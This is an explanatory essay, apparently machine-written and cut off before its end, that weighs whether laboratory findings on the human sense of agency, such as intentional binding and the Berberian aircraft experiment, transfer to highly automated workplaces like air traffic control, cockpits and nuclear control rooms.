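# Do laboratory findings on the sense of control hold in highly automated workplaces?

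## What the sense of control is, and what it would mean for a finding to transfer

The sense of control is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Psychologists usually call it the sense of agency. Most of what they know about it comes from small laboratory experiments in which people press keys and hear tones. Since about 2010, some researchers have also studied what happens to this experience when a machine takes over part of a task. Their results seem relevant to pilots, air traffic controllers and others who spend much of their working day watching automated systems.

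An air traffic controller has two aircraft on paths that will bring them too close together. Software detects the conflict and sends one aircraft a new heading. The aircraft turns, and a message on her screen confirms that the conflict is over. She touched nothing, but she followed the whole episode and would have stepped in if the software had chosen badly. Does she feel that she resolved the conflict, and could an experiment have predicted her answer? The best-known experiment that might have is in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012). It found that thirteen people with no particular expertise in controlling an aircraft felt less in control of a simulated one the more the autopilot did. Whether that finding transfers to the controller depends on what "control" means, how researchers measure it, and how much of the result has to hold at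 work to count as transfer.

### What the experience is

Agency differs from ownership, the sense that a moving limb is one's own. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difference with patients of the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield. When he stimulated their motor cortex while they were conscious, they made complex movements that looked voluntary. The arm that moved was theirs, but they said they had not done anything and that Penfield had "pulled it out" of them.

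The sense of agency also differs from a general belief in one's abilities. A person who has never tried to lift a weight may still believe that she could. *The sense of agency in emerging technologies for human–computer integration* (Cornelio, Haggard and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition under which she has a sense of agency over the weight only when she actually lifts it. The definition requires that she intends an outcome through her own action, that she voluntarily commands the movement, and that the outcome occurs. The controller wanted the conflict to end and it did, but no movement of hers ended it. Either the definition is read strictly and she has no sense of agency over the turn, or people who ask about it have a looser notion in mind, closer to the question "did you do that?". The aircraft experiment needs the looser notion, since participants only observed in its most automated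 condition.

Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, distinguishes the feeling of agency from the judgement of agency. The feeling is a background sense of being in charge that people have without thinking about it. The judgement is the conclusion they reach when they do think about it. The feeling depends mainly on signals from the body's control of movement, while the judgement also depends on beliefs and context. The two can differ. For example, someone alone in a room who presses a switch and sees something unexpected happen may not feel that she caused it, yet conclude that she must have because nobody else is there.

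Something similar can happen when people give orders to a machine, which is close to what a supervisor does. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026), participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice called out "left" or "right", and a character on the screen then moved that way to win or lose points. On an indirect measure, participants showed a feeling of agency over the computer's voice but not over the character's movement. When asked directly, though, participants who had chosen the direction mostly judged that they had caused the movement, while those who could only press the space bar and get a random direction mostly judged that they had not. So the controller's feeling of agency may differ from their judgement of it, and an experiment that predicts one need not predict the other.

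### Where it comes from

One account, the comparator model, places the source of the feeling in the system that controls movement. When the brain issues a motor command, it keeps a copy and uses it to predict what the movement will bring about, such as the new position of the finger and the click of the key. It then compares this prediction with the real feedback, and the person feels that she did it only if the two match. The model fits the fact that people can't tickle themselves, because a touch that the brain has predicted feels weaker. In an experiment that Berberian and colleagues describe, people moved one hand and a robotic device passed the movement on to their other palm. Delaying the touch by 100 to 300 milliseconds made it feel more ticklish, that is, more like somebody else's. The model implies that a controller who issued no command won't feel that she acted, because she has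 no prediction to match. In this plain form, it also suggests that removing her last keypress should weaken the feeling far more than removing the deciding that came before it.

The cue integration account, which Moore and co-workers developed, treats motor prediction as one source of evidence among several, including cues from the situation. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people infer that they caused an event when the thought of it came shortly before, when the thought fits the event, and when nothing else plausibly explains it. In one of his experiments, participants looked in a mirror and saw another person's arms where their own should have been. They felt more control over those arms if they heard each instruction before the arms moved. On the cue integration account, the brain weights such evidence by its reliability. *Intentional Binding and the Sense of Agency* (Moore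 and Obhi, 2012) reports a test in which a keypress produced a tone on either 75% or 50% of trials. At 75%, people perceived the press as shifted towards the tone even on trials without one. At 50%, they showed the shift only when the tone sounded. People seem to rely on prediction when it is reliable and on the outcome when it is not. If a controller had a heading in mind a moment before the software set it, two of Wegner's conditions would be met, though the software would be an obvious rival cause. She might then feel some agency without having moved, and a display that showed her the software's plan in advance might give her more. Moore adds that the cue integration account still needs more thorough examination.

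### How researchers measure it

It is easy to ask people for their judgement of agency. The thirteen participants in the aircraft experiment rated how strongly they had caused the avoiding manoeuvre from 0 to 3; Didion and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 4. However, people may give the rating they think the experimenter wants. The feeling of agency is harder to measure, because people hardly notice it until something goes wrong. Most researchers therefore infer it from how people perceive time. When people act voluntarily and their action has an effect, they tend to perceive the action and effect as closer together in time than they were. Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, named this intentional binding. Researchers commonly measure it in two ways.

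Their own method used the Libet clock, named after Benjamin Libet, who used it in the 1980s to time people's intentions. A hand circles a clock face on a screen once every 2,560 milliseconds, so each of the sixty minute marks stands for about 43 milliseconds. The participant presses a key whenever she likes, without picking a clock position beforehand, and a tone follows 250 milliseconds later. The hand keeps moving for another second or two. After it stops, she reports where it was when she pressed the key or, in other blocks of trials, when she heard the tone. In baseline blocks, she either presses the key and no tone follows, or hears a tone without having pressed the key.

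In an invented trial, a participant presses when the clock hand is at mark 20. The tone sounds 250 milliseconds later, with the hand at about 25.9, but she reports hearing it at mark 25, which is 37 milliseconds too early. To interpret this error, the researcher subtracts her usual error, measured in a baseline block where the tone sounds alone. If she places that tone 15 milliseconds too late on average, the tone has shifted by −37 − 15 = −52 milliseconds, towards the press. In another block she presses at mark 40 and reports 40.5, about 21 milliseconds late. When she presses without a tone, she is usually 6 milliseconds late, so the press has shifted by 15 milliseconds towards the tone. Together, the two shifts shrink the perceived interval from 250 milliseconds to 250 − 15 − 52 = 183.

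Haggard and colleagues obtained similar averages from nine people. The press shifted by 15 milliseconds and the tone by 46, leaving an interval of 189. When they used magnetic stimulation of the brain to make the finger twitch involuntarily, the events moved apart and the interval was 308. Individual reports varied much more than these shifts, with standard deviations of roughly 60 to 90 milliseconds, which is why each block contained forty trials and why a single trial like the invented one shows nothing. Subtracting the baseline also matters because people make errors when reading a moving clock hand. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) point out in *Decoding time from space*, for instance, that people misremember a moving object as further along than it was, and that the speed of the hand, the spread of attention and eye movements all affect the report.

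The other method, interval estimation, doesn't use the clock. The participant acts, an event follows, and she estimates the time between them. Suppose the true gap is 500 milliseconds. After choosing and pressing a key herself, she says 400, an error of −100. On a matched trial in which someone else moves her finger onto the key, she says 550, an error of +50. The 150-millisecond difference between the errors measures binding. Experimenters usually vary the real gap so that participants can't give the same answer every time. Didion and colleagues told participants to expect gaps of 50 to 1,000 milliseconds but used gaps of 200 to 700. They also gave them forty practice rounds, showing the correct answer after each estimate.

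The clock method shows whether the perceived time of the action, the effect or both has shifted, which interval estimation cannot do. But the clock takes a long time to administer, and watching its spinning hand is hard to combine with a visual task such as supervising traffic on a screen, so studies of automation tend to use interval estimation. Both methods give a result in milliseconds, from which researchers infer a feeling of control. Moore and Obhi call the link between the two compelling but not yet fully understood. *Methodological Factors Involved in the Study of Temporal Binding* recounts that some researchers prefer the term "causal binding" because they think perceived causation produces the binding.

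### Automation and the out-of-the-loop problem

In supervisory control, a person monitors an automated system, sets its goals and intervenes when necessary. How much she has to do depends on the level of automation, which is how much of detecting, deciding, preparing and executing an action the machine does. The aircraft experiment distinguished four levels of automation for a single manoeuvre.

| Level | Detects the conflict | Chooses the heading | Sets the heading | Engages it |
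|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Machine | Person | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision | Machine | Machine | Person | Person |
| Automatic decision and setting | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person |
| Full automatic control | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

Even under "full operator control", the machine does the detecting, so the comparison runs from partial to complete automation and never includes a person working unaided. The controller in the opening case is in the bottom row. A colleague who only clicks "accept" is one row higher, but her working day may not feel very different.

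Berberian and colleagues argue in their review that automating part of a job also changes the rest of it, though designers often assume otherwise. Their main reason is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have only been monitoring a system have difficulty taking over when it fails. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, offer several explanations. Vigilance declines when there is rarely anything to detect. People trust a system too much when it almost never errs. And people who watch passively, and get different feedback than they would by acting, lose track of what is going on, which the field calls losing situation awareness.

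Berberian and colleagues accept these explanations but think they leave out the prior question of what separates a supervisor who is in control from one who is merely complacent. They suggest that the difference is the sense of agency. They argue that automation distances pilots from the details of flying and often gives them little indication of what the equipment is doing. Pilots in that position start to wonder "who is in control now, the human or the machine?", as a human factors author quoted in the paper puts it. A pilot who no longer feels that she is causing the aircraft's behaviour may also stop anticipating it, which leaves her poorly prepared to take over. Berberian and colleagues even assume that the loss of situation awareness arises from a failure of the agency mechanism.

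That last step is a conjecture, and Berberian and colleagues treat it as one. Automation may well lower the sense of agency and also lead to poor takeovers without the first causing the second. A pilot could take over badly just because she was looking at the wrong display, while her weaker sense of control accurately reflected having had less to do. The researchers list as a next step testing whether systems that give people a stronger sense of agency also lead to better performance, which would begin to settle the matter. The conjecture is still the main reason for anyone outside psychology to care about small shifts in perceived time. If it is right, designers could use a measure of agency to spot an operator drifting out of the loop before anything has failed.

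### Felt control, actual control and job control

Felt control is an experience, while actual control is whether what a person does, or could do, affects what happens. Moore describes cases in which people feel control they don't have. Taxi drivers in St. Louis who played dice threw harder when they needed a high number and more gently when they needed a low one. Pedestrians press buttons at crossings where a timer runs the lights. In an early study of supervision summarised by Berberian and colleagues, people steered a semi-automatic robot past obstacles with 30%, 50% or 70% of the authority over it. Their sense of control depended on both their share of authority and how well the task went, so doing well may make operators feel more in control even when their authority has not increased. People could also have control without feeling it. An air traffic controller who can overrule every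 heading the software proposes has a great deal of actual control, but might still feel like a bystander.

Responsibility is separate from both the sense of control and actual control. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) reviews the same problem from the perspective of interface design, and singles out semi-automated systems whose human supervisor has to answer for failures. Such a supervisor can be fully accountable for an outcome even if she felt, and had, little control over it.

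Occupational research, a different field, studies job control, which is how much say workers have over the timing, method and content of their work. An air traffic controller may arrange her own shifts and breaks but spend all day watching software separate the aircraft. She has more job control than a colleague who follows a rigid rota and gives every heading herself, but less control over the aircraft. A survey of either kind of control would miss the other. The vocabulary makes them easy to confuse. Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) found that researchers on human-computer interaction often use "agency" and "autonomy" interchangeably, for anything from the implicit experience of causing an outcome to a person's material influence on a situation. A workplace study that reports a loss of "control" under automation may therefore concern something the laboratory experiments never measured.

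### What counts as transfer

A measure has construct validity if it captures what researchers use it to measure. Binding has construct validity as a measure of agency if a shorter perceived interval goes with a stronger feeling of control. A result has external validity if it also holds for people, tasks, settings and times other than those in the study. Either kind of validity can fail without the other. Binding might occur in every control room but reflect only the perception of cause and effect. Or it might measure agency well, but automation might reduce binding in novices and not in experienced staff.

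Berberian and colleagues write that the aircraft data lend external validity to intentional binding. They mean that an effect known from keys and tones also appeared in a richer task with longer delays, which is a fair claim. But they tested no controllers who had worked with the same software for ten years, so the data don't show whether the fall in felt control also occurs in such people. Researchers could test this in a full-scope simulator, a working replica of a real control room or cockpit in which qualified operators run realistic scenarios, or in a field study, in which people do their own job with the system they normally use.

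An experiment on the sense of control compares conditions by averaging over people and trials, so it does not predict what one controller will say on one afternoon. The difference it finds between conditions can carry over to work to different degrees.

The weakest kind of transfer is transfer in direction, where the same change moves the sense of control the same way at work as in the laboratory. For example, if people in the laboratory feel less in control, on average, when the machine does more, operators do too. This may be enough for a designer who is choosing between two versions of a display and wants operators to feel more involved.

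A finding transfers in size if the change in the workplace is about as large as the change in the laboratory. For example, as automation goes from its lowest to its highest level, ratings on a scale from 0 to 3 might fall from 2.5 to 0.5 among novices in the laboratory, but only from 2.5 to 2.2 among working controllers. The finding would then have transferred in direction but not in size, and an employer who rebuilt a control room because of the laboratory figures would have spent a lot for a very small gain in the controllers' sense of control. Sizes are also hard to compare in practice, because the comparison requires the same measure and comparable steps of automation in both places, and a rating of 2 may not mean the same to a novice as to someone who does the job for a living.

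A finding transfers in its consequences if the change in felt control goes with the same behaviour at work as in the laboratory, for example slower takeovers or less checking of what the machine has done. This grade of transfer also requires more from the laboratory research, which must first establish that the change has a consequence. Whether the consequence carries over does not depend in any simple way on the size of the change. A slight loss of felt control might matter a great deal to someone who has only seconds to take over, while an operator who can rely on training and procedures might act no differently after a large one.

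## The case that the findings carry over

People who expect working operators to react as novices do in the laboratory usually start from the aircraft experiment. Its task seems closer to supervision than pressing a key to hear a tone, and automation made a large and regular difference to participants' answers. They can also cite an old justification for artificial experiments and counts of how often laboratory and field results in psychology have agreed.

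### The aircraft experiment

Berberian and colleagues recruited thirteen participants, four of them women, from ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. Their average age was 32, and none knew why the researchers varied the automation.

Each participant sat in front of two screens. One showed the aircraft's planned path and the surrounding traffic, and the other was a touch screen with an autopilot panel. After a short wait, another aircraft appeared on the path, circled in red. In the least automated condition, the participant chose a new heading, dialled it in with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. A green light and a short sound confirmed the command. Then, after 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the conflict was over. The participant estimated the delay between the press and the message on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. The researchers had told participants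 that the delay could be anything from 1 to 2,999 milliseconds.

Every participant worked at all four levels of automation, in random order, with nine trials at each level, three for each delay. After each block of nine trials, participants gave a single rating of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvres. This produced 36 time estimates and four ratings per person, or 468 estimates and 52 ratings in all. The researchers compared each person's results across the four levels, so a consistent habit of overestimating time would affect every level and not distort the differences between them.

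The more the machine did, the longer the delay seemed. Berberian and colleagues interpret longer estimates as weaker binding, and so as a weaker sense of agency. The ratings fell with each step of automation too. For the estimates, the effect of automation was F(3,36) = 26.15. F compares the variation between conditions with the variation that the analysis can't explain, and it would be close to 1 if automation made no difference. Partial eta squared expresses the same result as a proportion:

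(3 × 26.15) / (3 × 26.15 + 36) = 0.69

Each participant's average estimate varied across levels of automation. A pattern common to all thirteen participants accounts for 69% of that variation, and individual departures from the pattern account for the rest. For the ratings, the common pattern accounts for 79% (F(3,36) = 46.20).

These figures are high, but they measure how consistently the participants reacted, not how strongly. A shift of 50 milliseconds that everyone showed could produce a higher figure than a shift of 300 milliseconds that varied from person to person. In the graph in Berberian and colleagues' review, the scale for the estimates runs only from 1.0 to 1.7 seconds, so the averages for the least and most automated levels differed by at most 0.7 seconds.

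The effect also depended on the real delay. Automation clearly lengthened the estimates at 1,500 and 2,250 milliseconds but had no significant effect at 750. Berberian and colleagues conclude that binding was absent at the shortest delay. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a result that missed a threshold of p < .01, with only three estimates per person in each condition. They note that 750 milliseconds counts as long in studies of keys and tones, so the delay was probably not too short for a difference to appear. They suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that suits the task. They compare this to rats, which learn most easily to avoid a food when the illness it causes comes after a delay that fits their digestion, rather than as soon as possible.

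The idea of a window is useful for applying the findings at work because it means binding may persist even when a machine takes a couple of seconds to respond. But if the window depends on the delays people are used to in a given task, we can't infer from an experiment with delays of up to 2.25 seconds where it lies for a controller who waits much longer to see a conflict disappear.

### Why Berberian and colleagues think the result reaches further

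In their review, Berberian and colleagues call binding a good candidate for studying how people interact with complex machinery, but they raise three problems with extending it to settings such as a cockpit. First, nearly all earlier experimenters had asked people to press a key and judge when the press or a tone occurred. Second, experimenters had usually compared fully voluntary with fully involuntary movements, which makes binding look all-or-nothing, whereas operators can feel more or less in control. Third, early results suggested that binding faded once the gap between action and effect exceeded a fraction of a second. This last problem looked less serious by the time of the review, because Buehner and Humphreys had found binding at gaps of up to 4 seconds and attributed the earlier limit to the Libet clock.

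The aircraft experiment bears on all three problems, and its most informative result concerns degrees of control. Three of the four levels of automation differed only in what happened before participants pressed a button. At each of these levels, they pressed the same button and estimated the interval between the press and the message. They gave longer estimates when the machine had chosen the heading, and longer ones still when it had also set the heading. Under full automation they pressed nothing, which complicates the comparison with that level. The plain comparator model doesn't predict the differences among the other three. Berberian and colleagues conclude that selecting and planning an action contribute to the sense of agency, as the cue integration account allows.

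Automation at work often makes the decision and leaves the operator only a final click, which is probably the best reason to take the experiment seriously outside the laboratory. If the result carries over, a controller who clicks "accept" on a heading the software has chosen will feel less in control than one who chose the heading herself, even though both make the same final movement. An employer who kept the click to keep staff involved would then find that it involves them less than expected.

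Berberian and colleagues also argue that their aircraft task resembles ordinary machine use. People regularly send a machine a command, wait, and watch how it responds, and they feel that they are controlling it as they do so. The aircraft task had the same sequence, so they say that their data "lend external validity to intentional binding". In the review, they add that the effect appeared even though the task was demanding and the simulator was far more complicated than the equipment experimenters usually use to look for such subtle shifts. This matters for control rooms because there would be little point in looking for the effect there if a busy task eliminated it.

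Berberian and colleagues go further when they write that the data confirm that "temporal distortions associated with agency occur in everyday life". A single session at a simulator is not everyday life, however familiar the sequence of command and response. The resemblance makes it more plausible that binding occurs when people use machines outside the laboratory, but it can't confirm that it does. Elsewhere they are more careful. They remark that airline passengers believe and hope that the pilot feels in personal control of the aircraft, and they present their method as a way to find out whether this is true, which leaves the sense of control of real pilots as a question for later.

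They also left for later work the question of whether people who feel more in control perform better. Ten years later, Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022), in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, gathered evidence that they might. They cite experiments suggesting that people monitor events more closely when they control them, and remember stimuli better when they feel agency over them. In several studies, brain activity associated with monitoring the consequences of an action was weaker when people felt less agency. In one driving study they cite, people braked more slowly in an emergency when using cruise control than when managing the speed themselves. In another, some drivers crashed into an object even though reminders had kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road.

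Pagliari and colleagues suggest that automation harms performance by weakening the sense of agency. The evidence is consistent with this, but different studies support different steps. To test the steps together, researchers would have to measure felt control and braking in the same drivers and check whether those who lost more felt control also braked later. Until then, the evidence that laboratory findings carry over is much stronger for the loss of felt control than for its consequences.

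### Whether the mechanism is what carries over

*In Defense of External Invalidity* (Mook, 1983) answers a general form of the objection that novices in front of two screens are not air traffic controllers. It points out that researchers often don't intend to generalise from an artificial setting to the world. They may want to know whether something can happen at all, even if it rarely does, or whether a theory correctly predicts what happens in the laboratory. An effect is also more impressive if it appears under artificial conditions that ought to prevent it. On this view, it is the theory tested in the laboratory that has to apply elsewhere. *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation* (Chow, 1987) similarly complains that both supporters and critics of experimental psychology still judged it by behaviourist ideas of science that cognitive psychologists no longer shared.

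Research on memory provides an example. In 1968, Dallett and Wilcox had people study and recall lists of words with their heads either inside or outside an oddly shaped box full of flashing coloured lights. People recalled the words best when they were in the same condition both times. The box had no counterpart outside the laboratory, but in 1975 Godden and Baddeley found the same pattern in scuba divers, who recalled words learned under water better under water, and words learned on land better on land. Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) cite both studies in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory* when discussing whether laboratory results generalise.

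In *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, Banaji and Crowder (1989) defended artificial methods by asking readers to imagine physics without vacuums or chemistry without test tubes. Research on agency can be defended in the same way. If people use their own part in choosing, preparing and carrying out an action as evidence that they caused its effect, then anyone whose part shrinks has less of this evidence, whether she has supervised aircraft for ten minutes or ten years. The screens, the scroll wheel and the participants' inexperience would then not stop the findings from carrying over to the workplace.

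I think this argument supports less than it seems to.

Psychologists can't yet predict how the sense of agency will change between the laboratory and the workplace. According to the cue integration account, the brain weighs each kind of evidence by its reliability. An experienced controller has evidence that novices lack, such as years of seeing how the software behaves, so the same mechanism might reduce her felt control much less, or not at all.

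Even in the laboratory, giving a machine part of the control can either raise or lower people's sense of agency. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which participants moved a dot and a computer ignored only their wrong commands. When a delayed response made the game very hard, participants felt more agency with this help than when the computer carried out every command. They had less control, but the dot did more of what they wanted. A single mechanism that weighs both a person's own part and the outcome could explain both this result and the aircraft result. Knowing the mechanism isn't enough to predict whether a given system at work will raise or lower the sense of agency.

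Mook's defence also applies only to researchers who don't generalise from their setting. Someone who cites the aircraft experiment to explain how pilots feel is generalising, and needs evidence that the theory holds for pilots. Godden and Baddeley got such evidence for memory by testing divers under water. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) quotes Mook's own statement that findings are ultimately of interest because "they help us understand everyday life".

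### How often laboratory and field results agree

When there is little direct evidence about a finding, one can look at how similar findings have fared. Anderson and colleagues found 21 meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many studies of the same question) that gave separate averages for the laboratory and the field. From these they took 38 pairs of effects, each measured as a difference between groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. Difficult goals, for example, improved performance by 0.62 in the laboratory and 0.44 in the field. Ingratiating behaviour improved evaluations by 0.38 in the laboratory, but its effect in the field was −0.07. Across all the pairs, the correlation between laboratory and field effects was .73, and Anderson and colleagues concluded that the laboratory "has been discovering truth, not triviality".

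A high correlation means that topics with larger effects in the laboratory tend to have larger effects in the field, but the effects can still differ in size or even direction. Suppose three laboratory effects are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the matching field effects are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the first effect has reversed, the second has vanished and the third has shrunk by two thirds.

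Mitchell therefore repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses and also counted reversals. His overall correlation, .71, was almost the same as before, but the correlation differed greatly between branches of psychology and between large and small effects.

| Laboratory effects | Pairs | Correlation with field effects | Reversed in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | .71 | 14% |
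| Industrial and organisational psychology | 72 | .89 | 3% |
| Personality psychology | 22 | .83 | 5% |
| Social psychology | 80 | .53 | 26% |
| Large effects, all branches | 38 | .83 | 3% |
| Medium effects, all branches | 66 | .56 | 6% |
| Small effects, all branches | 112 | .47 | 23% |

The correlation was so high in industrial and organisational psychology, the study of people at work, that it raised the overall figure from .55 to .71. The result for social psychology depends even more on which pairs are included. Mitchell left out one extreme pair, on how physical distance affects the boundaries of imaginary and real groups. Including it lowers the correlation for social psychology from .53 to .29, and the overall one from .71 to .64.

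Supporters of transfer can find encouragement in the aircraft experiment, which studied a kind of work and found a large effect, the two features that go with the best agreement in Mitchell's data. But its methods come from experimental psychology, for which Mitchell had only five pairs (correlation .61), too few to say much. Its partial eta squared of .69, from thirteen people, also does not translate directly into his scale, on which each large effect is an average from a meta-analysis. The experiment compared people with themselves, which removes much of the variation that makes effects look smaller in other designs.

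The way topics get into such a collection also favours agreement. A topic is included only if researchers have studied it often enough in both settings for someone to write a meta-analysis. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that these tend to be successful lines of research with sound theories and methods. Averaging also removes the quirks of individual studies, so the correlations describe what happens to well-established effects and are weak evidence about whether a single experiment's result will hold in the field. Anderson and colleagues also mention that field studies sometimes miss real effects or report false ones, which lowers the agreement even when the laboratory result is right.

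Agreement in size is weaker than agreement in direction. In Mitchell's data, the average effect was .17 in both settings, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average difference between them was only .01. But the differences had a standard deviation of .18, so laboratory effects commonly differed from their field counterparts by as much as the average effect. *Reconciling the Two Disciplines of Organisational Science* (Vanhove and Harms, 2015) compared 203 pairs that all concerned work, and found an average effect of .25 in the laboratory and .14 in the field. *Do Effect Sizes in Psychology Laboratory Experiments Mean Anything in Reality?* (Baumeister, 2020) offers a reason for such a gap. Experimenters design laboratory studies to isolate one effect, so they can show that a cause has an effect but can hardly predict its size in ordinary life.

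Publication can widen the gap further. Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) says that many articles report inflated laboratory effects because significant results are more likely to be published. It also criticises a leading textbook for citing Mitchell as evidence that laboratory effects recur in the field without mentioning the reversals. The British Psychological Society's *The Psychologist* concludes more cautiously that laboratory studies have a fairly good record in workplace research, but that this record doesn't show whether a particular effect will keep its strength or even its direction.

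Based on this record, it is a reasonable first guess, and perhaps a good one, that laboratory effects on the sense of control run in the same direction in highly automated workplaces. There is much less reason to expect them to be the same size, and judging by the figures for work, they are more likely to be smaller. The record doesn't show whether operators would behave differently if they felt less in control.

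### What supporters still want to find out

In their review, Berberian and colleagues call for more research on what the sense of agency contributes to the out-of-the-loop problem, and on how designers could strengthen that sense in highly automated systems. They hoped to use Wegner's conditions for this, for instance by letting operators know what the machine is about to do. But in their own early experiment with the semi-automatic robot, feedback about what the automation was about to do had no effect on participants' feeling of control. Neither did increasing the delay before their commands affected the robot from 400 to 1,000 milliseconds.

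They also propose using binding to measure how immersive a simulator is, since people in a simulated environment need to feel in control of what they do there. That would help researchers test transfer. If qualified operators felt little control in a simulator even when they did everything by hand, a further loss under automation would be hard to detect, and not finding one would be weak evidence about their real work.

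Pagliari and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations. They suggest that a system which explains its decisions will give users a stronger sense of agency, and that users will then accept it more readily. They cite a study in which people who felt less agency also found a system less acceptable, but they present the full chain from explanation to acceptance as a proposal. An explanation could also make people feel in control of a decision they can't change. Pagliari and colleagues recognise that such illusions raise ethical questions, which they would weigh against the benefit of keeping operators engaged.

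The SAGAS project studies the sense of agency in people who interact with AI systems. Its researchers aim to restore operators' sense of agency in settings close to daily life. They plan first to develop objective measures of agency for such settings, and then to study how a system's features, such as its explainability and predictability, affect agency in realistic experiments on tasks such as automated driving. The measure behind much of the laboratory evidence is hard to use in the settings where the findings are supposed to hold, because a driver in traffic can't stop after every manoeuvre to estimate a delay in milliseconds.

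The project's description also states that autopilot assistance significantly reduces pilots' feeling of control. If that refers to the aircraft experiment, the description is wrong about the participants, who were thirteen laboratory staff without flying expertise. It also treats as known something that Berberian and colleagues had hoped to test. Realistic driving experiments would bring the evidence closer to ordinary use of automation, but they would not show how people feel about a system they have supervised for years as their job.

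## The case that they cannot be assumed to carry over

Doubts about transfer come mainly from human factors researchers, who have studied how automation affects performance, workload and awareness for much longer than psychologists have studied how it affects the sense of control. One of the field's laboratory findings was plausible and supported by many experiments, but when two researchers tested it with licensed nuclear operators, they did not find the expected pattern. Human factors researchers still disagree about whether the test was fair.

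### An old worry

In a 1967 article, Alphonse Chapanis, one of the founders of human factors engineering, advised great caution in using laboratory results to solve practical problems. He argued that experimenters can vary only a few things at once, and that the things they leave out may matter more at work. He also noted that they tend to measure whatever is convenient.

Laboratory findings on vigilance, for example, may not apply to real monitoring jobs. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Many later experiments found a similar decline, which became a common explanation for lapses by radar and sonar operators. In 1987, Robert Mackie questioned whether researchers were ready to recommend remedies, because the laboratory tasks had so little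 in common with the jobs. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because workplaces don't usually record the signals that operators miss.

One response is to check each finding separately. Researchers working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, then tested whether the findings held for formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. Nobody has published a comparable check for the sense of control, but researchers have attempted one for the lumberjack effect, another laboratory finding about automation.

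### The lumberjack effect

The lumberjack effect is named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. The more of a task a machine does, the better the person and the machine perform together while the machine works, and the worse the person copes when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of software that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. Surgeons with a more automated version should work faster and more accurately as long as it is reliable, but do worse than surgeons with a less automated version when it makes an error.

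Onnasch led the main test of the idea, a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The stages of a task ran from gathering information to choosing and carrying out an action, and automation counted as greater if it extended to later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers used ranks. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, and gave two conditions the same rank if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose that people perform significantly better with the highest of three degrees of automation than with the other two, which do not differ. Two of the three pairs of conditions are in the same order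 in both rankings, and the remaining pair is tied for performance, so

tau = 2 / √(3 × 2) = 0.82

The averages across experiments were as follows.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while automation works | 16 | .51 |
| Main task after automation breaks down | 9 | −.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |

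All four averages are in the predicted direction, but the benefit to routine performance is much better established than the losses in performance after a breakdown and in situation awareness. The p-values for these losses were .03 and .05 respectively, from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would have doubled both values. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and showed no relation in four.

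The researchers also looked separately at six experiments in which automation went from informing people to choosing an action for them. The average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown, but only two of the six experiments measured the latter, so the −.90 is based on very little data. Participants in the aircraft experiment also felt less in control after a similar change, when the machine chose the heading.

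Most of the participants in the meta-analysis were students. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, make this a main objection in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone else. Two of these tested military personnel on tasks at best partly related to their expertise. The other two tested air traffic controllers and airline pilots. Tau was zero on every outcome for the controllers. The only figure available for the pilots was for routine performance, where tau was 1, as predicted. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for the effect in complex work, though they accept that it may help designers of simpler systems.

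But an experiment scores zero in this analysis whenever it finds no significant difference, and small experiments often miss real differences. One of the two military experiments had six participants, and the other had three in each condition. Critics of Jamieson and Skraaning later noted that the military experiments and the one with controllers all showed non-significant trends in the predicted direction. In one of the military experiments, though, more automation went with significantly worse routine performance, contrary to the lumberjack effect. The meta-analysis also found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but it included so few experiments on experts that it was very unlikely to detect such a change.

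### The test with licensed operators

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning describe four of their own simulator studies, which gradually turned them against models of this kind.

In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. Researchers used performance data, video, interviews and an expert observer's judgement to look for moments when the operators had lost touch with the process. They identified 17 probable cases. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The study varied displays, staffing and the difficulty of the scenarios rather than the degree of automation, so it provides little evidence about whether more automation would have made things worse.

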